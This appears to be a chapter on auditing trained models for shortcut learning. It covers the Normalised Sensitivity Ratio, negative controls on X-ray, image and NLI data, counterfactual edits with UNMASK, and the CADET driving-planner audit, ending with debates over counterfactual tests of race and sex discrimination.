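The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio is the method from Vlontzos and colleagues for examining a model that is already trained. The calculation is simple.

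1. Choose one site as the reference.
2. At another site, take each record and replace the value of one feature with a value drawn at random from the reference site. Leave everything else alone.
3. Run the original and the altered record through the model, note the size of the change in the output, and average these changes over many records and draws.
4. Repeat for every other site, which gives one average change per site.
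5. Divide the variance of these averages by the square of their mean.

The method classifies the feature as causal if the ratio is zero, meaning the swap had the same average effect at every site, and as spurious if the ratio is positive, meaning the effect varied. "Spurious" here means that the feature predicts the outcome only through a shared confounder, and that its average shifts from site to site.

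Suppose that a model's output rises by 1 for each unit of image brightness, and that brightness varies within each site with a standard deviation of 1. Even if all the sites have the same average brightness, swapping in another image's value changes the output by 1.13 on average. The paper's formula gives these results for two sites compared with a reference:

| Average brightness relative to the reference | Average changes in the output | Ratio |
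|---|---|---|
| The same at both sites | 1.13 and 1.13 | 0 |
| 1 higher and 2 higher | 1.40 and 2.10 | 0.04 |
| 1 higher and 1 lower | 1.40 and 1.40 | 0 |

In the second row, the mean change is 1.75 and the variance is about 0.12, so the variance divided by the squared mean is 0.04. In the third row, the sites differ just as clearly but are equally far from the reference, so the two changes are identical and the test misses the shortcut.

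Choosing another reference solves this. With the brightest site as the reference, the other two are 1 and 2 units away, and the ratio is 0.04 again. Vlontzos and colleagues suggest trying every site as the reference and keeping the highest ratio. With three or more sites and this simple kind of shift, at least one choice always works unless the sites are all alike. Trying every site also creates more opportunities for a false alarm.

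Two sites would never be enough, because they would give a single average change, and the variance of one number is zero. Small shifts are also hard to detect. When a shift is small compared with the variation within a site, halving it cuts the ratio to about a sixteenth. A feature that mixes a real cause with a shortcut is harder to detect than the pure shortcut because its average moves less.

In simulations that met its conditions (at least five sites, unequal shifts, and a shift at least as large as the variation within a site), the method separated spurious features from causal ones perfectly in all 30 runs, with an AUC of 1.000. AUC here means the chance that a random spurious feature has a higher ratio than a random causal one. With equal shifts, the AUC was around 0.5 or lower.

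### What the ratio leaves out

The calculation uses the inputs and the model's outputs but not the outcome, so it cannot show whether the link between a feature and the disease has changed.

For a linear model, the weight on brightness cancels out of the ratio. If the weight were 0.1, the changes in the second row would be 0.14 and 0.21, and the ratio would still be 0.04. An auditor could compute the ratio from the brightness of the images at each site, and would need the model only to confirm that the weight was not zero. Vlontzos and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the test can detect a shortcut to which the model gives little weight. But a trivial shortcut and a dominant one can also get the same ratio, so an auditor should always report the average changes alongside it.

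Suppose half the X-rays at every hospital carry a sticker. Staff at Hospital A put it on sick patients' X-rays, while staff at the other hospitals put it on healthy patients'. The sticker is equally common everywhere, so its ratio is zero and the method classifies it as causal. A model that learned at Hospital A to associate the sticker with sickness would fail badly at the other hospitals, and testing it there would immediately reveal the problem.

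The method can also make the opposite mistake and reject a sound feature, such as age, because its distribution differs between sites. Vlontzos and colleagues recommend checking first that the averages of the supposedly causal features are stable. But this check requires the auditor to know already which features are supposed to be causal, which is much of what the test was meant to establish.

The results on real data were much weaker than in the simulations. The main test used 17,379 records from a bike-sharing scheme, divided into five environments by month. Vlontzos and colleagues treated eight features, including temperature, humidity and the hour of the day, as causes of bike use, and four (season, month, weekday and year) as proxies or trends. AUCs for different versions of the method ranged from 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.69. On a second dataset, about wine quality,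 they ranged from 0.44 to 0.63.

The paper emphasises a different number, a precision of 0.75 among the seven features ranked most likely to be causal. This is only slightly above the average of 0.67 expected from picking seven features at random, since eight of the 12 features were on the causal list. The paper also reports classifying 10 of the 12 features correctly and missing four, which cannot both be true.

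The set-up did not meet the method's conditions either. Causal features are supposed to keep the same distribution across environments, but average temperature, which was on the causal list, differed by 6 to 9°C. Month and season were bound to differ because the environments were defined by month. Weekday was also labelled a non-cause of cycling, which is odd because "working day" counted as a cause.

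The version with the best AUC, 0.69, fits a separate model in each environment. Another version's AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.66 only after the researchers made its model fit the data less closely. Either approach would leave auditors testing a different model from the deployed one.

Still, the method is easy to run. The bike-sharing calculations took under three minutes on one processor core, and the auditor does not need to see inside the model. It could help auditors pick out features for closer examination, particularly where laboratories or scanners are known to be calibrated differently. On the current evidence, it should not be used to decide whether a company has broken the law.

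### A shortcut that every hospital shares

Comparing sites cannot expose a shortcut that works equally well at all of them. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube is much easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead.

Suppose that at every hospital in a country, 80% of the X-rays showing a pneumothorax were taken after a doctor had inserted a chest tube to treat it. A model that detected only the tube would find 80% of the cases at each hospital. Its score would be excellent and almost perfectly stable, and testing it at another 50 hospitals would only make it look more trustworthy. But in an emergency department, where patients arrive without tubes, it would find no cases, because it detects the disease only in people whose doctors have already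 diagnosed and treated it.

The same difficulty affects invariant causal prediction, invariant risk minimization and the Normalised Sensitivity Ratio. All of them rely on differences between environments, but hospitals with similar habits use the tube in similar ways. The auditor would see a difference immediately by comparing X-rays from before and after treatment.

The choice of environments matters more than their number. Three hospitals with the same scanner and treatment guidelines may be a weaker test than two departments in one building. To choose well, an auditor has to ask how the data came about: who ordered the X-ray, what they suspected, which machine they used and what treatment the patient had already received. Doctors and radiographers at the hospital can answer these questions much better than the model's developer.

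### When a sound feature fails

A model can also lose accuracy at a new site without using any shortcut. Suppose it relies only on the lungs and detects 90% of severe pneumonia cases and 50% of mild ones at every site. It would detect 82% of all cases at a hospital where 80% are severe, but only 58% where 20% are severe. The auditor would see a large drop, although the model works the same way at both hospitals. Comparing the hospitals separately on severe and mild cases would show that the detection rates for each are unchanged.

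The labels may differ too. At Mount Sinai, the software that labelled the X-rays counted a case as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The labels at NIH and in Indiana were stricter. The same prediction could therefore be correct under one site's definition and wrong under another's. Having the same radiologists relabel a sample from each site would remove this doubt, at some expense.

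Auditors can also compare a model moved from another site with one trained locally. By this comparison, the NIH model transferred worse than the Mount Sinai model. Its AUC at Mount Sinai was 0.107 below the local model's, while the Mount Sinai model's AUC at NIH was only 0.033 below the local model's 0.750. Comparing each model's AUC at its own site with its AUC at the other gives the opposite ranking, with a drop of 0.085 for the Mount Sinai model and 0.055 for the NIH model. That comparison doesn't account for NIH's X-rays being harder to classify, even for the model trained there.

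Even this comparison can mislead, because a local model may outperform an outside model partly by using local shortcuts. Mount Sinai's model could have learned to recognise the scanners used on the wards, which would raise its score and make the outside model look worse than it was. To check for this, an auditor could score both models separately on the wards and in the emergency department.

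## Negative controls

A negative control can sometimes expose a shortcut, such as the chest tube, that comparing hospitals cannot reveal because all of them share it. It is a test that should show no effect if the model works as claimed, so any effect signals a problem. Epidemiologists borrowed the idea from laboratory scientists, who often repeat an experiment without its key ingredient.

### From flu shots to X-rays

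Suppose a study finds that older people who had a flu shot were half as likely to die over the winter as those who didn't. The vaccine may have saved them, but frail people are more likely to die and may also be less likely to get to a clinic, which would make the vaccine look better than it is. To check, the researchers could use broken bones as a negative control outcome, since a flu shot can't prevent a fall. If the vaccinated group also had half as many fractures, frailty probably explains some of the difference in deaths. The researchers could also use a tetanus booster, which does nothing against flu, as a negative control exposure and compare deaths among people with and without a recent one.

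*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) credits Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) with popularising the term in epidemiology. It sets two conditions for a control. First, the control must have no causal link to the treatment or outcome under study, so flu shots must not affect fractures, and boosters must not affect winter deaths. Second, the control must share the bias that worries the researchers. Fractures are useful only if frailty causes falls as well as deaths, and the booster is useful only if frail people are also less likely to have had one.

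Researchers cannot verify from the data that a negative control has the same bias as the main analysis, so they have to argue that it does, and they rarely make that argument. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of those papers explained why the control should share the bias.

To apply negative controls to a model, an auditor can treat the input as the exposure and the label as the outcome. The auditor can keep the label and use an input that should not reveal it, such as a chest X-ray without the lungs. Alternatively, the auditor can keep the input and use a label the input should not reveal, such as what the patient likes to drink. In both cases, the model should do no better than guessing. If it does better, it is getting information by an unintended route.

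### A shortcut in the data or in the model

A negative control can support the finding that the data contain a usable shortcut or the finding that the deployed model uses it. These findings are easy to confuse, and which one the control supports depends mostly on which model the auditor runs.

| What the auditor does | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|
| Trains a new model on inputs without the relevant part | The data contain a usable shortcut |
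| Trains a new model to predict something the inputs should not reveal | The inputs carry unintended information, which is a usable shortcut only if it also predicts the real outcome |
| Gives the deployed model inputs without the relevant part | The deployed model can use what remains, at least when the relevant part is missing |
| Retrains many versions of the model, varying how strongly they encode an attribute | This way of training tends to produce models whose errors depend on the attribute |

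### X-rays without lungs

In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) covered the centre of chest X-rays with a black square, hiding most of the lungs, and trained a standard image network to identify which of four public collections each image came from. One of these collections supplied the COVID-19 cases for most early papers. With the largest square, the network's AUC for telling two collections apart ranged from 0.93 to 0.999, depending on the pair. Because the collections differed visibly in contrast and proportions, Maguolo and Nanni then evened out the contrast and cropped the images, but the lowest AUC was still 0.92.

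A model could recognise the source of the COVID-19 cases even with most of the lungs hidden. Maguolo and Nanni also note that COVID-Net, which reached several hospitals, may have learned to recognise age, because the healthy X-rays in its training data came from children.

In another experiment, networks were trained to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, using two of the three non-COVID collections, and tested on the third. The lungs were still missing, so the AUC should have been 0.50. It was 0.68, 0.62 or 0.36, depending on which collection was left out. The 0.36 is no more reassuring than the 0.68, because an AUC well below 0.50 means that the images still carry information but the model ranks them in the wrong order. The network had probably learned what its two non-COVID collections looked like and classified anything unfamiliar as COVID-19.

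Maguolo and Nanni conclude that networks in the published studies were learning patterns unrelated to the disease. But they trained their own networks and never ran the published ones, so their experiments support only the claim that a network could have scored well on such data without any view of the lungs. The drop in accuracy that DeGrave's team found on outside X-rays is better evidence of what a trained model does.

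### Pictures without objects

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) ran both kinds of test on the same pictures. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and fish, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Then they removed the objects, or pasted them onto other backgrounds.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on backgrounds alone | Accuracy on objects with a background from the same class | Accuracy on objects with a random background |
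|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds alone | about 40–50% | – | – |
| Ordinary pictures in the nine classes | 42–46% | 76–91% | 54–78% |
| Ordinary pictures from all of ImageNet | 12–21% | 70–85% | 56–78% |
| Objects on random backgrounds | about 15% | – | – |

The top row shows that backgrounds contain a usable shortcut. An auditor who trained a new model on backgrounds would get this result whichever model a company had deployed. But the models trained on ordinary pictures differed greatly in how well they could use backgrounds alone. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference, and found no evidence that the number of classes or the amount of training data was responsible.

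Testing the deployed model on backgrounds alone can also mislead auditors, because a model that scores near chance may still use backgrounds when an object is present. EfficientNet-B0, trained on all of ImageNet, got 11.9% on backgrounds alone, barely better than guessing. But its accuracy on pasted objects was 79.7% with backgrounds from the right class and 67.8% with random ones, so the background still influenced many of its decisions. A picture with no object is unlike anything the network saw in training, so its output for such a picture may not show how it handles normal ones.

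Pasting objects onto new backgrounds also creates unnatural pictures. EfficientNet-B0 got 95.6% on the original photographs, and its accuracy fell by 27.8 percentage points when the objects appeared on random backgrounds. It fell by 15.9 points even when the new background came from the right class, so only the other 11.9 points measure the effect of a misleading background. Without the same-class pictures, an auditor would have estimated that effect at more than twice its size.

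How the object is removed also matters. Xiao and colleagues sometimes blacked out the object along its outline, which leaves a silhouette that can still be recognized as, for example, a bird. In other versions they blacked out a rectangle around the object, which hides the outline but still shows the object's size and proportions, or filled the rectangle with copies of the background. An auditor can repeat a test with several kinds of filling to see whether the result depends on one of them. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) does this for the opposite test, which keeps the object and replaces the background with black, white or random noise.

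### Sentences without their context

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The hypothesis alone should rarely be enough to decide. Researchers built SNLI, a large dataset for this task, by showing photo captions to paid workers, who wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption.

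Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers who wrote the hypotheses had predictable habits. They often wrote contradictions by adding a word like "nobody" or "never", and if the caption mentioned a dog, they might write about a cat. For hypotheses that followed from the caption, they used general words like "animal" and "outdoors", both of which appeared in the example in their instructions. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses got 67.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common answer.

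Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same test with a neural network on ten datasets. The network scored 69.0% on SNLI and did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of the ten datasets. On one of those six, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result of 80.6% for a model given both sentences.

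Gururangan and colleagues then tested models that read both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on items the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on items it got wrong. They took the gap as a sign that the models relied heavily on clues in the hypothesis. But a model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would have scored zero on the items that classifier got wrong, so the best model must have used the premise in many cases. Those items may also be harder for other reasons.

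A more direct test is to change the premise so that the correct answer changes, and see whether the model's answer changes to match. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) ran this test on items that a hypothesis-only model could solve, and found that the full models did use the premise even though their training data contained the shortcut. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models still rely on the partial input, depending on the task and the data, so an auditor has to test the particular model.

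Data written by language models can have the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI. The classifiers scored 64% and 72% on SNLI's test items, but 82% and 88% on items written by GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contained many of the same clues, in a form that was easier to exploit. A developer who uses a language model to write an audit's test questions should run this control on them first.

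### Beer, beans and knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) kept the images intact and changed what the model had to predict. They had more than 25,000 knee X-rays from an American arthritis research programme, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, and trained networks to predict whether the patients avoided refried beans or beer. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

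Networks that predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays were relying on clues such as the X-ray equipment and the clinic. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that removing these clues helped only a little, because the networks used others. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

Suppose two clinics have 1,000 patients each, and 600 patients avoid beans at one and 300 at the other. A model that recognises only the clinic would predict bean avoidance with an AUC of 0.65. If arthritis were equally common at both clinics, the same model would predict arthritis with an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. The bean result is therefore a warning about an arthritis model only if the shared-bias condition holds, meaning that the same clues also predict arthritis.

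In a passage that Health Imaging quotes, Hill and colleagues write that a model's ability to learn such clues "merely establishes potential" and does not mean that a model trained for another task uses them.

The other condition is that the input contains no legitimate evidence of the answer, and experts can be wrong about that. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) notes that networks can predict from retinal photographs whether people smoke, and from knee X-rays how much pain they feel. Networks can also predict sex from medical images, so a difference in how much beer men and women drink could explain part of the 0.73. The network would then be using a real feature of the patient's body, though still a poor reason for a diagnosis.

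Auditors can check for such routes by testing how well the obvious candidates alone predict the odd outcome. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) did this after finding that networks could identify patients' race from chest X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, while the images gave 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with similar body-mass indexes, so body size could not explain the result. For the beer prediction, an auditor could start with age, sex and clinic.

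### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

A model encodes an attribute if the attribute can be recovered from the model's internal activations. Chest X-ray models often encode age, though nobody trained them to. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for testing whether this encoding makes the models' errors depend on age.

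1. Give the model a second task, predicting the patient's age, alongside the diagnosis.
2. Train many versions, pushing some to keep information about age and others to discard it.
3. Measure how well a simple predictor can recover age from each version's internal numbers.
4. Measure how much each version's error rates vary with the patient's age.
5. Check whether the versions that encode age more strongly also have more uneven errors.

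If the model's errors do not depend on its encoding of age, changing the encoding should not systematically change the errors. Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an attribute that makes a model's performance less equal without considerably improving it. This differs from the usual meaning, since such an attribute could actually cause the disease.

The researchers trained 125 versions of the model for each dataset, using 25 settings with five random seeds each. To check the method, they removed selected patients from an X-ray dataset to create a biased version and a balanced one. Patients with fluid around the lungs were on average about three years older than the others in the original data, 11 years older in the biased version, and roughly the same age in the balanced version. A positive correlation below means that stronger encoding went with more uneven errors.

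| Task | Attribute | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | Age | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid around the lungs, biased data | Age | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Fluid around the lungs, balanced data | Age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The method detected a strong effect where the researchers had planted one and no significant effect where they had removed it. Among the experiment's models that encoded age about equally well, those trained on balanced data had error rates that differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age, compared with 47% for those trained on biased data. An auditor who finds that a model encodes age has therefore not shown that age affects its errors.

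Surprisingly, Brown and colleagues found no clear pattern of shortcut learning for acne. Patients with acne were almost 19 years younger on average than the others, and the models encoded age and were much worse at detecting acne in older patients. Brown and colleagues suggest that acne may look different in older people or have less reliable labels. But the correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that they counted as a shortcut for fluid around the lungs, and with a few more model versions, acne might have counted as one too.

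The method suits attributes that have both legitimate and illegitimate uses. For example, *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (2025) concerns a scan for artery disease in the limbs. Sex affects the scans through skin and fat thickness, and it may also affect the risk of disease.

Brown and colleagues say their method detects a shortcut in the training setup but does not measure how strong it is. The deployed model is only one of the models that setup could produce, and D'Amour and colleagues found that models from the same setup can behave quite differently. The method also needs the training data, patients' demographic details and enough computing power to train the model repeatedly, so the company would probably have to run it under the auditor's supervision. Companies that build on someone else's model may not have the original training data. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026)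 warns that shortcuts in a large pre-trained model can spread to many medical tools built on it.

### When a control finds nothing

A control can miss a problem because the test was too small. With 50 sick and 50 healthy patients, a model with no information will have an AUC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of tests. An AUC of 0.58 on X-rays without lungs would therefore show very little. With 1,000 patients in each group, the range narrows to 0.475 to 0.525. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding before the test what will count as no effect, which stops a company from choosing a generous range afterwards.

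Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn in *Negative controls* that two problems can also cancel out. Suppose the sticker marks sick patients at Hospital A but healthy ones at Hospital B, and the hospitals have equal numbers of patients, half of whom have pneumonia at each. A model given only the sticker or only the hospital will be right half the time, but a model given both can be right every time.

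The same thing happens with text. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) found that adding a single word from the premise was enough to solve 15% of the SNLI items that hypothesis-only models had failed on. In Poliak and colleagues' study, the hypothesis-only network gained nothing on the SICK dataset. But Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the number of words shared by the two sentences helps predict the answer in SICK, and a hypothesis-only network can't count shared words because it sees only one of the sentences.

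Auditors should also try a control on models already known to rely, or not to rely, on the spurious feature. Xiao and colleagues trained models on images with random backgrounds, which gave little information about the label, and these models scored close to chance when shown only backgrounds. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added hospital tags and other signals to training images. They counted a model as reliant on a signal if adding it switched the model's answer to the class paired with it more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it did so less than 10% of the time. Some of the audit tools they tested gave false alarms on the clean models.

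Blacking out the lungs, the most obvious control, would not expose a model that relies on the chest tube. It would usually hide most of the tube too, so a tube detector's accuracy could drop to chance and the model would pass. A better control would use X-rays of patients whose lung has fully re-expanded but who still have the tube in. These are ordinary images, and the correct answer is that there is no collapsed lung. If the model flags most of them, but few similar X-rays without a tube, it is probably detecting the tube. However, the auditor can design this test only if they already suspect the tube.

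## Counterfactual edits and counterfactual data augmentation

An auditor who suspects that the model relies on the chest tube could also erase the tube from an X-ray with image-editing software and run both versions through the model. The altered copy is a counterfactual edit, which changes one feature that should not affect the correct answer. The lung is still collapsed, so a sound model's output should barely change.

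Developers also add edited copies to the training data, to weaken the model's reliance on a feature. This is counterfactual data augmentation.

### Measuring reliance with pairs

Suppose an auditor has *n* X-rays and an edited copy of each. The effect of the feature is the average difference between the model's two outputs:

effect = (1/*n*) × Σ [*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*ᵢ′)]

Here *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the output for an original X-ray and *f*(*x*ᵢ′) is the output for its copy. If the model's average predicted probability of collapse is 0.85 with the tube and 0.30 without it, the effect is 0.55.

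This is direct evidence of reliance because the two images show the same lung, from the same patient and scanner, and differ only in what the auditor changed. In ordinary hospital records, patients with tubes also tend to be sicker and to have had more treatment, so a gap between their scores and other patients' scores could have many explanations.

But an average change in score can hide reliance on a feature. In the earlier example, a sticker marks sick patients at Hospital A and healthy ones at Hospital B. If a model has learned both associations, erasing the sticker from sick patients' X-rays at A lowers their scores, erasing it from healthy patients' X-rays at B raises theirs, and the average change could be zero. The auditor should therefore also report the average size of the changes, ignoring their direction.

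### UNMASK

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this kind of test for text in *UNMASK*. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019, on MNLI and then examined them. MNLI is a large dataset for the same task as SNLI, natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

1. **Propose cues.** GPT-4o read small batches of training examples without their labels and suggested superficial patterns. It wrote each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "never" or "not" in the second sentence. Removing duplicates and faulty rules cut 625 suggestions to 172.
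2. **Screen them statistically.** The researchers measured how well each rule predicted each label, corrected for the number of comparisons, and repeated the test on examples they had set aside. They kept the ten highest-scoring rules.
3. **Look for signs of use.** They took real examples where the cue was present but pointed to the wrong label, and checked whether the model chose that label unusually often.
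4. **Edit the cue out.** GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the cue without changing the correct answer. The rule itself confirmed the removal, and a second language model judged whether the answer still held. Failed edits went back to GPT-4o with feedback.
5. **Compare the pairs.** A cue counted as used if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

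For both models, all ten cues passed the third step, which uses only observation. The edits then confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, so observation alone would have overstated the number of cues with experimental support. Four of the ten appear below.

| Cue | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | BERT's average drop, in points | Counted as used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.5 | 106 | 15.0 | Both |
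| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | 421 | 7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.1 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |

The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the cue, so 1 means no association. In the last row, 83% of the examples with the cue were contradictions, compared with about a third of the rest.

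Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as proof that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. The principle is right, but this row is a poor example. BERT's average drop of 7.4 points was almost the same as the 7.9 for negation, which counted as used because it was tested on 421 pairs instead of 27. The researchers calculated that the smaller test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. An auditor could say that the model's use of this cue is unproven, but not that the model ignores it.

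The difference between the two models is better evidence. On the same edits, BERT's probabilities fell by 7 to 10 points for three cues, while RoBERTa's fell by less than 3.

### When the edit changes the answer

One reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 left the correct answer unchanged. These were 49 of the 50 edits for detecting toxic comments and 45 of the 50 for inference. The five inference failures were subtle, such as softening "never" to "rarely", and a more lenient reviewer might have passed them all.

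Even a few such errors matter when the effects are small. Suppose a perfect model assigns a probability of 1 to contradiction on 100 examples, and the edits accidentally change the correct label of ten of them. The model correctly drops its probability to 0 on those ten, so its average falls by 10 points. This is a larger drop than BERT's for negation, even though the perfect model uses no shortcut.

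Edit errors probably don't explain everything, because some edits that affected BERT barely affected RoBERTa. An auditor could settle the question by also making control edits that reword each example about as much but leave the cue in place. Xiao and colleagues did something similar when they pasted objects onto new backgrounds from images of the same class.

The toxicity results are less certain. Removing the cues lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 24 to 67 points, and removing words for religion, race or sexual orientation lowered it by around 40 to 50. However, the program removed several cues at once when they occurred together, so each figure is an upper limit on what one cue contributes. When it removed them one at a time, nine of the ten still affected BERT.

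The largest drop came from words like "idiot" and "stupid". It makes sense for a toxicity filter to use insults, but a moderator might also reasonably want it to catch the same insult in other words. The edits measure how much the model relies on these words, and the people responsible for the filter have to decide whether that reliance is a fault.

In film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found cues such as "terrible" and "superb". They had enough examples to test 13 of these cues, and found that BERT relied on none of them. BERT may still use the word "terrible", because the edits had to keep a bad review bad, so the remaining text still expressed the same opinion and BERT could recognise it. The result also comes from one model trained once on each dataset.

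The method can find only cues that someone can write as a rule, such as the number of shared words. Sarcasm, a writer's style and the look of one hospital's X-rays are hard to detect with code. In one set of chatbot answers, none of 95 candidate rules passed the statistical screening, and the researchers could not tell whether the data were clean or the rules were too crude. Still, a full run on the inference data cost less than $10 in language-model fees, so most companies could afford it.

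### An audit of driving planners

Edits alone cannot show whether a model should react to a feature. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this problem for driving planners, which turn camera images into a path for the car to follow over the next few seconds. A planner learns by imitating human drivers, so it might learn to brake near mailboxes if the drivers in its training data often happened to slow down there.

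The audit removes one detected object at a time from the planner's internal list and measures how far the planned path moves. Removing a pedestrian who is stepping into the road should move the path a long way, but so would removing a mailbox that the planner has wrongly learned to avoid. To separate these cases, Guo and colleagues added a simple physical model that estimates whether an object could affect the drive, based on its type, whether it is in or heading for the car's path, and how soon the car would hit it. The audit flags objects whose removal moves the path but that the physical model rates as unable to affect the drive.

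They tried this on 400 artificial scenes with a mock planner. They knew every right answer because they had programmed the planner to brake for real hazards, for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards in sunshine. In the table, precision is the share of flagged objects that were shortcuts, recall is the share of shortcuts that the audit flagged, and F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

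| What the audit uses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the path | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Physical model | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Invariance across sun, rain and night | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Influence and physical model together | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The scenes contained about 265 shortcuts. Influence alone would flag around 720 objects to find 244 of them, and the combined score would flag around 250 to find 236. The combined score's F1 stayed at 0.90 or higher when the researchers added errors to the objects' positions and speeds. The invariance test did badly partly because the planner braked for mailboxes in every kind of weather, just as a model could rely on chest tubes at every hospital.

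These figures depend on how strongly the planner relies on its shortcuts. Across four mock planners, F1 ranged from 0.61 with weak reliance to 0.96 with strong reliance. When Guo and colleagues inserted new irrelevant objects into the scenes, the audit missed 20% of them, mostly because each moved the path too little to reach the threshold. A planner that relied slightly on each of many irrelevant objects could therefore escape detection.

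The team also audited SparseDrive, a real planner, on 81 moments of recorded driving. Objects that could matter had on average 9.5 times as much influence as objects that could not. But the most influential irrelevant object at each moment moved the path about as much as an average relevant one, which Guo and colleagues describe as occasionally severe reliance on shortcuts. That comparison is slightly biased against the planner, because it sets the most extreme of up to 50 objects against an average. Nobody knows how many of the flags were correct, because real recordings have no list of shortcuts to check them against.

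The physical model comes from the auditor's knowledge of the world, and it can be wrong. A parked ice-cream van beside the road is physically irrelevant by this measure, yet a careful driver slows down near one in case a child runs out. Medicine rarely has a rule as simple as time to collision, so an auditor there would need clinicians to say which parts of an image can matter.

Guo and colleagues also found a flaw in their own scoring method. They had planned to measure a repaired planner's stability by deleting the objects that the physical model classified as irrelevant. A repair that had already deleted those objects scored a perfect 1.00 because there was nothing left to delete, so they switched to objects inserted afterwards. An auditor should be suspicious of any company that used the same rule to fix its model and to evaluate the fix.

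### Changing a name and changing a race

Critics argue that nobody can change a person's race or sex without changing anything else, the way one can remove a mailbox from a street scene. If they are right, that would be a problem for one of the most trusted tests of discrimination.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) randomly put Black-sounding or white-sounding names on résumés and sent them to employers. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) reports that résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, and that improving the résumé made more difference for those names. An auditor can run a stricter version on hiring software by submitting the same résumé twice with only the name changed, whereas a human recruiter would notice the duplicate. In 2020 the US Supreme Court described a similar test for causation under Title VII,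 which is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object that sex and race are not single things that can vary while everything else stays the same. Causal diagrams assume that one cause-and-effect link can change without disturbing the others (modularity). In the usual diagram of the Berkeley admissions data, sex affects which department people apply to, and both affect admission. To find the direct effect of sex, the analyst imagines changing an applicant's sex while holding the department fixed.

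Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what being a woman or a man means in a society. If an analyst's diagram strips them away, only a bodily trait remains, like shoe size. But people object to sex discrimination because of what sex means socially, so the diagram leaves out what makes the discrimination wrong. They think most interpretations of the résumé studies make the same mistake. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, similarly warns that imagining someone with a different race or gender can require an incoherent theory of what those categories are.

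Mossé and colleagues give the example of an analyst who changes an applicant's race from Black to white but keeps the first name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution. The name and degree now suggest something different to a reader, so the analyst has not held them fixed in the relevant sense.

Defenders of the tests have mostly replied by choosing something easier to change. Greiner and Rubin look at the employer's perception of race, and Weinberger at signals of race, such as a name. Sen and Wasow treat race as a bundle of parts, and count it as discrimination if any part causes worse treatment.

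Mossé and colleagues find these replies inadequate and offer another. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object because it is crimson and also because it is red. "Crimson" and "red" describe the same cause at two levels of detail. Mossé and colleagues suggest that race is likewise a higher-level description of many social and natural traits. Changing race then means changing some of those traits, so it is not a problem that race can't be changed while they all stay the same. The researcher must state which traits count, and others can dispute the list.

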